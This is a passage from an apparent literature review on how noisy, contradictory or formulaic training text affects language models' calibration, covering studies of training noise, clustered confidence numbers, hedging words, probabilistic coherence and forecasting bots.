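Peng and Jin also tested more realistic errors by training translation and summarization models on a mixture of good examples and the output of partly trained models. With 50% errors, the loss rose by 31.5% for translation and 17.9% for summarization. They attribute the difference to the longer source texts in summarization, which narrow down the correct output. The two tasks differ in other ways too, but if that explanation holds, bad percentages should do the most harm on pages with little other evidence about the event.

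Noise can also make training fail. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) inserted tokens drawn at random from a set of only five. In a deep model with 2.5 billion parameters, 5% noise made the loss rise sharply and not recover in 15% of runs. Noise drawn from more of the vocabulary caused fewer failures, which may explain why Ru and colleagues saw none. But developers would notice a failed run, so this kind of failure is unlikely to produce an assistant whose confidence is slightly wrong.

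The order of training may also matter. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, first trained models briefly on artificial sequences with hidden patterns. During later training on noisy text, these models gradually relied less on one random token when predicting the next. With 15% noise, a 1-billion-parameter model needed up to 49% less text to reach the same loss as a model trained without the artificial sequences. The method also lowered the loss on naturally messy web pages, but the experiment did not test whether it helps against errors in fluent prose.

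### Contradictory answers

Contradictory text is a closer match to incoherent probability language, because each version looks reasonable on its own. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the text the errors were random, and in another they consistently followed a single false rule for each type of problem.

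To measure which solution a model favoured, Krestnikov listed every wrong solution that the error-making program could have produced, and calculated

share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + total P of all possible wrong solutions).

A model that copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. The largest of the four main models, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0% against random errors, and 59.4% on a separate set of problems. No model favoured the correct solution over one that followed the consistent false rule.

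Earlier studies mostly compared the correct answer with one wrong answer at a time, which exaggerates the effect. Suppose an error can take 12 forms, about the average in Krestnikov's problems. A model that copies frequencies gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and each wrong one about 4%. The correct solution is then more likely than any single wrong one, even though the wrong solutions together are just as likely. The table shows how much the two measures differed for the same models.

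| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: correct solution wins one-to-one | Random errors: share of correct solution | Consistent false rule: share of correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Small models assign probability to solutions that never appeared in their training text, so their very low shares don't mean that they favored errors. Even when the training text contained no errors, the smallest model scored only 64.1% on a similar test, compared with 99.7% for the largest. The shares slightly below 50% in the last column are mainly due to the false solutions being a little shorter, since shorter texts tend to get more probability.

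Krestnikov had made the same mistake in an earlier version of the work. With two false rules instead of one, the correct solution's success rate in one-to-one comparisons rose from 47% to 79%, which looked like strong evidence that models filter out unpredictable errors. But the share hardly moved, from 47.9% to 47.8%, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim.

The preference for correct solutions over random errors persisted when the errors outnumbered the correct solutions. With two random errors for every correct solution, a model that copied the training frequencies would score 33.3%, and the 86-million-parameter model scored 44.9%. With four, copying would give 20%, and the model scored 36.1%. By contrast, when the consistent false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and when it supplied 80%, in 90%. These comparisons are fair because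 each problem had only one false solution.

An error's predictability seems to matter more than its complexity. In another experiment, with models of up to 3.08 billion parameters, one digit in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared in the text. The share of the correct answer fell to between 43% and 45%, while it stayed at about 55% when the errors were random. The models still gave the correct answer more probability than the wrong answer determined by the digit, so they hadn't simply adopted the error. They may instead have become less sure of the correct answer, but the saved results aren't enough to tell.

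One type of consistent error didn't fit the pattern. In the largest model, the correct version had a share of 55.6% against a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution. Krestnikov has no established explanation for this result, but it makes it too strong to say that models never resist consistent errors.

### Random and systematic probability errors

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with probabilities, so applying its results to them is an inference. A template that picks percentages at random resembles the experiment's random errors. A model trained on such pages might give the informed figure slightly more weight than its frequency in the text warrants. But this advantage was small even in mathematics, where the problem determines the answer. It could easily be smaller or absent for match predictions, because team news doesn't determine the chance of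 a home win and informed writers disagree by several points.

A site that adds ten percentage points to every home team's chances resembles the consistent false rule. Nothing in training would mark its figures as wrong. The single-digit experiment suggests that the bias could also depend on something visible on the page. For instance, a site might exaggerate only the chances of famous clubs, and a model could learn to do the same.

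Errors can be consistent in this sense and still break the rules of probability. Suppose a site takes accurate chances of 45%, 30% and 25% for a match and inflates each by a third, giving 60%, 40% and 33%. These add up to 133%, and the site makes the same mistake for every match. The figures are incoherent but easy to predict, so training offers no clear protection against them. Betting odds that a site presents as true chances are a real example.

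### Clues to a reliable source

In the maths experiments, correct and false solutions had the same style, but on the web, style may help a model separate good sources from bad ones. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting sets of facts, such as different birthplaces and employers, each written in a different style. The researchers then checked which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability.

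The model favoured the newspaper version over the novel-style version in 63.9% of tests, and over the social media version in 60.7%. It favoured correct spelling over poor spelling in 59.5%. Each fact had one competing version that appeared equally often, so these scores don't have the bias that Krestnikov found. They count a narrow preference the same as a wide one, so they show how often the model preferred one style but not how strongly.

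Li and colleagues tested where such preferences come from by inventing two groups of newspapers and making one group's statements agree more often with the rest of the training text. The model came to favour that group's statements about other people too. This would work well when most text is accurate, but sites that copy the same inflated figure also agree with each other. Software can also write match previews in flawless newspaper style, which might give bad percentages more weight than the same figures would get in a badly spelled forum post.

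In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would trust some sources more than others without any cues from style. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements that linked made-up names to famous people, each marked with one of two random strings of letters. Statements with one string agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the data, and statements with the other contradicted them. They then trained the model on new statements marked with one string or the other, without any questions that could show which were right.

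When the researchers asked about the new names, the model made more use of the statements with the reliable string. The effect was small but persisted across 20 repetitions, and it first became noticeable in models with about 1 billion parameters. It remains puzzling that, when asked directly whom a name referred to, the model did better on statements with a completely new string than on those with the reliable one.

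A model would need a similar way to learn which sites' probability claims to trust. Match reports could provide it, because they record who won. But a single result is weak evidence of how good a forecast was, so a model would have to connect many forecasts from one site with their results, which appear in other documents. This would be much harder than learning from the invented names, where one contradictory answer was enough to expose a false statement.

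When style and source don't settle a contradiction, models seem to retain both versions. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) further trained four models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had two biographies that disagreed about one fact. They then examined the models' internal predictions at each layer. The versions of GPT-2 XL trained with and without contradictions both became steadily more certain through the earlier layers. In roughly the last eight of its 48 layers, the version trained with contradictions became less certain as probability spread to competing answers.

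The researchers could also switch the model's answer by amplifying the internal components that contributed most to the answer it hadn't given. This worked in 84% to 99% of cases, depending on the model, although it worked less well for facts about real people and events. The contradictory biography therefore hadn't simply overwritten the original.

If probability claims work the same way, a model trained on both 65% and 48% for Northgate may store two competing figures instead of a single figure in between. Its answer could then change with the wording of the question. The spread of probability across its possible answers would correctly reflect the disagreement between sources, but Pham and colleagues didn't test whether models mention such disagreement when asked how sure they are.

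### Junk tweets and lasting harm

Bad text can also affect abilities that have little to do with its subject. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) gave four models further training on posts from Twitter, now X. They defined junk posts in two ways. The first definition covered very short posts with more than 500 likes, reposts and replies, which they compared with long posts that nobody had reacted to. The second covered posts that an AI model judged to have superficial content or an attention-seeking style. Every model then went through a further round of instruction training.

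The table shows how often Llama 3 8B correctly answered difficult school science questions after this training, when it could reason step by step. Before the training, it scored 77.2%.

| Share of junk | Junk defined by popularity and length | Junk defined by content and style |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| 20% | 71.2% | 77.6% |
| 50% | 69.3% | 77.3% |
| 80% | 64.1% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 57.2% | 67.7% |

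With the first definition, accuracy fell steadily as the share of junk text rose. On a test of finding the most common words in a long text, the score dropped from 83.7 to 52.3. Much of the decline in reasoning came from skipped steps. With the second definition, accuracy on the science questions did not fall at 80% junk, but it did fall when all the text was junk. "Junk" is therefore too broad a category to predict an effect, and any study of probability text would have to specify the fault it introduces.

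More instruction training and more clean text repaired only part of the damage, so later training doesn't necessarily undo what earlier text taught. But the doses of junk were shares of a small final dataset, with about 1.2 million tokens of each kind of post under the first definition, whereas junk in pretraining is mixed with trillions of other tokens. Xing and colleagues also didn't measure calibration, so any loss of accuracy may or may not have come with more overconfidence.

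### A weak test of calibration

In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured calibration at different proportions of unchecked, model-generated training data. They fine-tuned models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on five tasks, with up to half of the examples synthetic. For a 6.9-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, they report that 30% synthetic data raised the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.08 to 0.14, while accuracy barely changed, from 24.1% to 23.8%. Accuracy fell clearly only after a second round of training on fresh synthetic data. They conclude that worsening calibration is an early warning of falling accuracy.

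The paper contradicts itself on this point. Elsewhere it reports 19.3% accuracy for the same model and task after the same first round with 30% synthetic data. If that figure is correct, accuracy had already dropped by almost five percentage points, so calibration didn't fall first.

The study would be limited evidence about web text even without this problem. Du and colleagues fine-tuned models for particular tasks and explicitly excluded the case in which synthetic text reaches training data through the web. They measured confidence as the probability of the model's preferred answer, not as a figure the model writes. At most, the result suggests that unchecked machine-written examples can make answer probabilities less reliable, and it provides no evidence about contradictory percentages.

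### What loss and accuracy miss

Researchers could add a calibration test to any of these experiments. The existing measurements are a poor substitute because loss is averaged over all tokens, and very few tokens belong to probability statements. Suppose one token in 10,000 does, and bad pages raise the loss on those tokens by 1, which cuts the probability of the right figure by almost two-thirds. The average loss would rise by only 0.0001. In the experiments by Guo, Peng and colleagues, the final loss of otherwise identical runs on clean text varied by about 0.001, ten times as much.

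Accuracy has a different blind spot, because it depends only on which answer comes first, whatever confidence the model gives it.

A low loss doesn't guarantee calibration on clean questions. The theory Nakkiran and colleagues propose covers only questions that resemble the training text. If half of that text is random, a model calibrated to it will be too cautious about clean text, as Peng and Jin's figures suggest.

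A model's stated confidence can go wrong without any sign in the training loss. Cacioli's two fine-tuned copies both ended with a loss of about 0.11 on their own training examples, because they had memorized their figures equally well. The difference appeared only when they stated their confidence on new questions.

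## How calibrated and coherent are the probabilities that models state?

A model can have low loss and high accuracy while its stated confidence is wrong, so researchers have to examine the stated probabilities directly. Current models often state probabilities that are too high, cluster on a few round numbers and sometimes contradict each other. Yet forecasting systems built from such models now do about as well as professional forecasters. The studies don't show what causes any of these results, because they compared models, prompts and scales without varying the training text.

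Early studies disagreed about how far to trust stated confidence. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had models judge a proposed answer and took the probability of the reply "true" as their confidence. Tian and colleagues (2023) asked for a number along with the answer and found that number better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling. Xiong and colleagues (2023) instead found that agreement among sampled answers outperformed stated confidence. Kim and Kang, who review this work, show that such findings can depend on how researchers take the measurements.

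### A few favourite numbers

When models state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, they leave most of the numbers unused. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) gave six models roughly 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school maths and common misconceptions. Each model had to rate its confidence in each answer with a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible numbers.

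| Model | Most common number | Share of replies | Accuracy of those replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% |

Gemini therefore claimed absolute certainty for about two-thirds of its answers and was wrong on about a fifth of those.

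The size of this overconfidence is unclear. Dai and Wang report that GPT-5.2 solved 78% of the maths problems and Gemini 75%, although much older models solved nearly all of them. If the marking missed correct answers, the models would look more overconfident than they are. The results are also oddly regular. For all six models, accuracy at the favourite number is exactly four percentage points lower on the maths problems than on the knowledge questions, and exactly four points lower again on the misconceptions. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

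The preference for round numbers persisted on unusual scales. On a scale from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's replies were multiples of five, though only a fifth of the numbers on that scale are. On a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence, a model that was 90% sure should have written 96. The models' answers bunched even more tightly near the top instead of spreading over the new range. Dai and Wang attribute these patterns to how often certain numbers appear in pretraining text, but they examined the models' token probabilities, not the text.

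They recommend a scale from 0 to 20, which lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) of all six models. GPT-5.2's fell from 0.08 to 0.05 and Gemini's from 0.15 to 0.11. The improvement is a little surprising, because the scale's 21 steps correspond exactly to the multiples of five that models already prefer. Much of it may come from how ECE sorts answers into bins. GPT-5.2's ECE on the knowledge questions fell from 0.082 to 0.054 with bins of equal width, but only from 0.051 to 0.048 with bins that each held the same number of answers.

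Dai and Wang also found that the shorter scale helped separate right answers from wrong ones, but their figures conflict. They report that on the 0–100 scale, Gemini stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one 79% of the time, counting ties as half. By their other figures, Gemini gave about 60% of its wrong answers a confidence of 100, which no right answer can exceed. That would limit the score to about 62%. The 0–20 scale may still be an improvement, but these figures are weak evidence for it.

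*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) provides independent evidence of this clustering. When Qwen3-32B labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, it used only eight confidence values, and more than half of its replies gave exactly 95%. This makes it hard to accept only the surest answers, because there are few cut-offs to choose from. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next available cut-off raised accuracy to 98.7% but rejected 39.7%.

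The model's token probabilities contain finer distinctions than those eight values. Merdjanovska and colleagues weighted each possible digit by its probability instead of using the number the model wrote. Suppose the first digit is 9 with a probability of 80% and 8 with a probability of 20%, and the second is 5 with a probability of 70% and 0 with a probability of 30%. The model will usually write "95", but the weighted value is 88 + 3.5 = 91.5. On the film reviews, this method produced 630 different values and reached 98% accuracy by rejecting only 28.1% of answers. But it barely improved calibration, as the average ECE across four datasets went from 0.235 to 0.234.

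### How the method changes the verdict

Clustering can also reverse a comparison between measures of confidence. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five measures by plotting the accuracy of a model's remaining answers against the share of least confident answers rejected, and scored each measure by the area under the curve. A measure with few distinct values gives only a few points on this curve. When the researchers joined the points with straight lines, agreement among four sampled answers ranked first, at 0.808. When they used steps instead, it ranked last, at 0.683. Steps are fairer because straight lines include accuracy at cut-offs that don't exist.

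The prompt also affects comparisons between stated confidence and token probabilities. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it, across 20 combinations of model and question set. On average, the chance that a right answer scored higher than a wrong one was 0.702 for stated confidence. For token probabilities, it was 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Either measure could therefore look better for the same answers, depending on the prompt used to compute the token probabilities.

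Switching between the bare question and the original prompt changed which measure had the better ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations. Token probabilities were usually too low after the bare question and always too high after the original prompt, so they tended to do better with the original prompt when the model got most answers right. Most of the difference came from telling the model to give only a short answer. Asking it for a probability as well added little. Different prompts may explain part of the disagreement between the early studies.

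Stated confidence was poorly calibrated in every comparison in these tests, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.433. The five main models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. In a further test, Kim and Kang supplied an answer and had the model write only the probability. Its stated confidence barely separated correct answers from plausible wrong answers from other models, and it tended to be higher for the model's own wrong answers.

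### What models mean by "likely"

Chatbots usually express doubt in words, and their users have to guess what probability a word stands for. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with the 123 people in the University of Illinois survey. GPT-3.5's numbers differed significantly from people's for 11 of 17 phrases, and GPT-4's for 12. GPT-4's typical answer was the same as people's for "almost certain" and "about even" but 15 points away for "likely". The language of the prompt made a larger difference for some phrases. GPT-4's typical number for "we doubt" changed by 40 points between English and Chinese prompts, although some of that may come from the translation.

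*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 probability expressions. On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did but gave most of them somewhat higher probabilities. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. A model that calls a side effect "unlikely" may mean a higher risk than the patient understands. The models were more coherent than people in one respect, because their averages for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96%, which is closer to 100% than people's total of 85%.

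The same study tested how consistently each model translated between numbers and phrases. The researchers drew a random number from 0 to 100 and asked the model for a word or phrase that described it. In a separate query, they asked what number that phrase meant. The answers differed from the original number by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5. Some error is unavoidable because one phrase has to cover many numbers. GPT-5.5 gave 15 distinct numbers in reply, so its average error would have been at least 1.7 points even with perfect consistency, and most of its actual error came from inconsistency.

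Answering "50" every time would give an average error of 25 points. Four of the smaller models did worse, including GPT-5.4 nano at 26.8 and Llama 3 8B at 27.7. Asking models to explain their numbers usually made their answers more stable but caused some strange mistakes. One model gave "almost certain" a probability of 1% because it had estimated how often the exact text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing.

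Knowing what "likely" means doesn't ensure that a model uses the word at the right time. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, compared the epistemic markers of 13 models with their answer probabilities on 11 question sets. They estimated these probabilities by sampling further responses to each question and counting how many were consistent with the original sentence. If a model wrote "I think" in three sentences, and 90%, 80% and 70% of its other responses were consistent with them, its "I think" stood for the average, 80%. This approach lets each model give a marker its own meaning, as long as it uses the marker consistently.

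Consistency was fairly good within one question set but worse across sets. For GPT-5, a marker's value differed from the answer probability of individual sentences by an average of 0.11 when both came from the same set, and by 0.26 when they came from different sets. Most models ranked their markers in a similar order across sets, but much of that similarity came from the difference between hedging and not hedging at all. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences without a marker, the average rank correlation between question sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Readers can therefore learn something from whether these models hedge, but often little from whether they choose "probably" or "I think".

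Whether words or numbers are better calibrated depends on the questions. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) used people's ratings to train a small program that converts hedged sentences into percentages. The table shows the ECE of GPT-5 mini on three sets of factual questions.

| How the researchers measured confidence | SimpleQA | NQ-Open | PopQA |
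|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of ordinary answers | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Wording, after an instruction to hedge when unsure | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Stated number | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Numbers were better calibrated than words on SimpleQA, where the model got only about a fifth of the answers right, but worse calibrated on the two easier sets. Sampling was best calibrated on all three. A simple instruction to hedge also improved calibration every time, so some of the overconfidence in ordinary answers reflects a default style that a prompt can change. The conversion from words to numbers is less certain than it looks, because Tao and colleagues discarded about three-quarters of the human ratings for being too far from the average, which hides much of the disagreement about what a hedge means.

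### Contradictory probabilities

Zhu and Griffiths tested coherence by combining answers to separate questions. They asked four older models, including GPT-4, about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. One of their checks was

P(rain) + P(cold but no rain) − P(rain or cold) = 0.

A day that is rainy or cold is either rainy, or cold without rain, so the probabilities of those two cases must add up to the probability that the day is rainy or cold. Subtracting that probability from their sum should therefore give zero, but the models' answers usually gave a total above zero. This check adds two probabilities and subtracts one. The totals were higher still in checks with two more added terms than subtracted terms, and people make the same errors.

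One explanation is that models shift each answer towards 50%. Suppose the coherent probabilities are 30%, 20% and 50%, and a model moves each one a fifth of the way to 50%. It answers 34%, 26% and 50%, so adding the first two and subtracting the third gives 10% instead of zero. In a check with two added and two subtracted terms, the shifts cancel out. Larger models made smaller errors, but none was fully coherent.

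Potash tested seven much newer models on a different rule, the law of total probability. Suppose Northgate's striker has a 70% chance of being fit, and the team has a 60% chance of winning with the striker and a 40% chance without. The overall chance of winning must be 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%. Potash gave the models sets of records and asked in separate conversations for the overall probability and for each of its parts. In most tasks, the models had to infer a hidden factor from the records, such as whether a newspaper was careful or careless based on its past reports.

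The table gives the gap between each model's direct answer and the answer implied by its answers to the parts of the question. The gap is in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Potash used three wordings of some questions to estimate how much of the gap persisted across wordings.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) |
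| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) |

Coherence varied about 4.5-fold between the best and worst models. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were off by less than two percentage points on average. The persistent gap can exceed the average gap because it gives extra weight to large errors. It does so for DeepSeek, which was nearly exact on most questions and far off on a few. Averaging several answers would reduce GLM's errors, which mostly changed with the wording, but Gemini's would largely remain.

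A single error by DeepSeek shows what a violation looks like. In this task, the records stated every number the model needed. They covered 300 batteries from two production lines, and the question was how likely a random battery would be to keep more than 80% of its capacity if someone charged it slowly, whichever line it came from. DeepSeek correctly put the chance that a battery came from the older line at 54%. It also gave the right success rates for slow charging, which were 79.1% for the older line and 38.6% for the newer one. These answers imply

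0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386 = 60.5%.

But when Potash asked for the overall probability directly, DeepSeek answered 67.35%. That is the success rate among the batteries that technicians had actually charged slowly, most of which came from the better-performing older line.

The models had little trouble with simpler rules. When Potash asked separately about mutually exclusive possibilities, each model's answers typically added up to within two percentage points of 100%, so errors like the Northgate preview's total of 135% seem uncommon in these models, at least when the prompt contains the evidence. No single bias explains the harder cases. On the same group of questions, DeepSeek's direct answers tended to be higher than its answers about the parts implied, while Gemini's tended to be lower.

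Incoherent answers were also less accurate. Each model's error was two to five times as large on questions with a large gap as on those with a small one. Part of this difference is inevitable, because two conflicting answers can't both be right. Longer reasoning didn't make a model more coherent when Potash compared different wordings of the same question. The ranking of the models is less certain, because it rests on 90 comparisons per model and the models ran at different reasoning settings.

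### Forecasts that match the professionals

Results from forecasting tournaments are much more favourable. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best forecasting bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (p = 0.935). They had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

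The questions are about real events whose outcomes the bots can't look up. For example, the forecasting site Metaculus, which runs the tournament, cites a question from the spring round about how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) points out that scores on such questions are meaningful only when compared with other forecasters' scores, because anyone can do well on easy questions. The tie therefore shows that the best bots forecast about as well as skilled people, but it doesn't measure their ECE.

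Results on a second benchmark are similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

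These results show that pretraining on web text, with all its bad probabilities, doesn't prevent a system from producing good ones. They show much less about the probabilities a model learned to state in pretraining, because the systems add so much to the model. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters what it finds. Several models then make forecasts, and another model examines their reasoning and gives the final probability. Other entrants to the benchmark may also use models with extra training.

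Such additions can correct or hide a single model's faults. Current information can replace a vague impression from training text, and combining several forecasts can cancel some of their random errors. Metaculus concluded from a survey of 39 bot developers that, when everyone uses leading models, how they build the rest of the system has a much larger effect. In Wilson's comparison, a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, although the ten best bots had tied with them. Someone who asks a chatbot once for Northgate's chances gets one model's figure, with no other forecasts to correct it.

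## Do models learn how to state confidence from their training text?

When a chatbot says it is "90% sure" of an answer, it may be imitating the way people express confidence in its training text, or it may be reporting an internal estimate of whether the answer is right. Pages like the Northgate preview could harm calibration more in the first case, because the wording of the training text would be the only basis for the figure.

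The two accounts predict different behaviour, and there is evidence for both. If models copy the way their training text states confidence, their stated confidence should depend on the style of a question and on who is asking, even when the facts are the same. If they report an estimate, their stated confidence should vary from answer to answer even when the style stays fixed.

### Courtesy that looks like doubt

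In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 318 million parameters only on Classical Chinese, the literary language of China until the early twentieth century. The 1.56 billion tokens came from histories, Buddhist and Confucian texts, medical books and poetry, and included no English letters or Arabic numerals. The model had no post-training, so it could have learned to express doubt only from this text.

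The researchers first checked whether the model could tell real history from invented history. They measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 31 means the model was about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among 31 equally likely tokens. Across 92 prompts of each kind, the average was 31.3 for real events and 74.7 for invented ones, or 2.39 times as high. The average was highest, at 132.8, for prompts that added an invented detail to a real event. One such prompt said that the poet Su Shi passed the imperial examination of 1057, which is true, and then presented the art of flying, which is invented.

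Some of this gap probably comes from familiar wording. The full prompts about real events appeared in the training text once at most, but parts of them were common. "Huo Qubing marched from Longxi" appeared 40 times, while the phrase for attacking the Arab Empire, from an invented prompt, never appeared. The model may have responded to familiar combinations of names and actions, not to whether the events happened. Even so, a model could use unfamiliarity as a signal to express doubt.

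The model that Chen and colleagues tested did not learn to state its confidence from its training text. They sampled 30 to 50 replies to each prompt and counted expressions such as "do not know" and "have not heard". The rate was 8.3% for familiar questions and 3.5% for unfamiliar ones. When asked what the internet was, the model wrote something like a Qing dynasty regulation on manufacturing. As training went on, the perplexity ratio on a small set of test prompts rose from 1.21 to 1.50, but hedging on unfamiliar questions stayed between about 2% and 8%, with no upward trend.

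They explain the hedges as a courtesy. Officials in the old texts often begin with "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed, confident answer. The model learned to use the formula in such exchanges, and a question about the internet doesn't resemble them. This is plausible, but a direct test would need a second model trained on the same texts with the courteous formulas removed.

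The difference between 8.3% and 3.5% is also less certain than its p-value of 0.023 would indicate. The calculation treats seven snapshots of a single training run as independent observations, although each developed from the one before. For this reason, Chen and colleagues call the result suggestive. They also didn't adjust the p-value for the number of comparisons they made.

They ran similar tests on English and Japanese base models. The table shows the smallest and largest model of each family.

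| Model | Perplexity ratio, invented to real events | Hedging on familiar questions | Hedging on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese, 318 million parameters | 2.39 | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 (English), 124 million | 1.70 | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| GPT-2 (English), 1.56 billion | 2.51 | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| rinna (Japanese), 110 million | 0.55 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| rinna (Japanese), 1.3 billion | 1.57 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

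None of the eight models Chen and colleagues tested hedged significantly more on unfamiliar questions. The Japanese models hardly hedged, which they attribute to the confident style of Wikipedia. But these models also trained on CC-100, a large collection of web text, so Wikipedia can't be the whole explanation.

The English test had only 10 familiar and 20 unfamiliar questions, and the Japanese one had five of each, so either could easily have missed a modest difference. The largest GPT-2 model did hedge somewhat more on unfamiliar questions, but the results show that small base models don't do so reliably. Chen and colleagues go further and argue that models need explicit training to do this, but they tested no model above 1.56 billion parameters.

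The minister's formula closely resembles a percentage from a random template. The minister uses it whether or not they know the answer, just as the template gives "65%" whether or not the team is strong. A model can learn to predict both kinds of text without connecting the words to any evidence.

The analogy fails because the formula follows a social rule. Contemporary readers presumably recognized it as politeness, and a model can learn when it is likely to appear. A random percentage follows no rule, so a model can learn only how often each figure occurs. The formula is also about what a speaker knows, whereas "65%" is about a football match. A corpus without Arabic numerals can't show what models learn from percentages.

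### Familiar words and social roles

Web text contains many conventions for expressing confidence. Ulmer and colleagues counted percentages and epistemic markers in several kinds of English text. Newspapers used 100% especially often, since people in them often claim to be completely certain, and 50% was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. Zhou and colleagues had already found a similarly uneven distribution in the Pile.

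Ulmer and colleagues then asked six commercial models questions from a range of academic subjects, and compared how often the markers appeared in the models' answers and in the texts. They used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings by looking at every pair of items. Without ties, it is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs.

For epistemic markers, tau ranged from 0.33 to 0.53, which means that in about 67% to 77% of pairs, the marker that was more common in the text was also more common in the models' answers. For percentages, tau ranged from 0.06 (close to chance) to 0.47, or about 53% to 74% of pairs.

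The match in word frequency is weak evidence of copying. Ulmer and colleagues couldn't confirm that any of the models had trained on these texts. "Probably" is also common in almost all English writing, so even someone who had never seen these texts would use it more often than "conceivably". And a match in overall frequency doesn't show whether a model uses a word when it is unsure.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on style. They asked the same models 250 trivia questions in different social settings, with the model playing an employee trying to impress a boss, a suspect facing an interrogator, or a citizen addressing a monarch. In the neutral version, most models either didn't state their confidence or stated it only in words or only in numbers. In strict hierarchies, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers.

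Calibration also varied widely between settings, although the questions were identical. In some combinations of model and setting, the model used strong expressions when it was right and hedged when it was wrong, while in others it did the reverse.

People also hedge more with their superiors, so the models seem to have learned when people hedge as well as the words they use to do it. But the prompts told the models to play a role, and changing how they spoke was a reasonable response. All six models had also gone through post-training, which could have taught them the same behaviour.

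### Tracing a confidence figure to training documents

To link stated confidence to particular documents, Xia and colleagues developed a method called TracVC. They applied it to models from the OLMo family, whose developers publish their training data. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers a question. A second prompt then asks for the probability that the answer is correct, and the model writes a number between 0 and 1.
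2. A search program finds the ten training documents whose words best match the question and answer, and the ten that best match the request for a probability and the model's reply. These are the content set and the confidence set.
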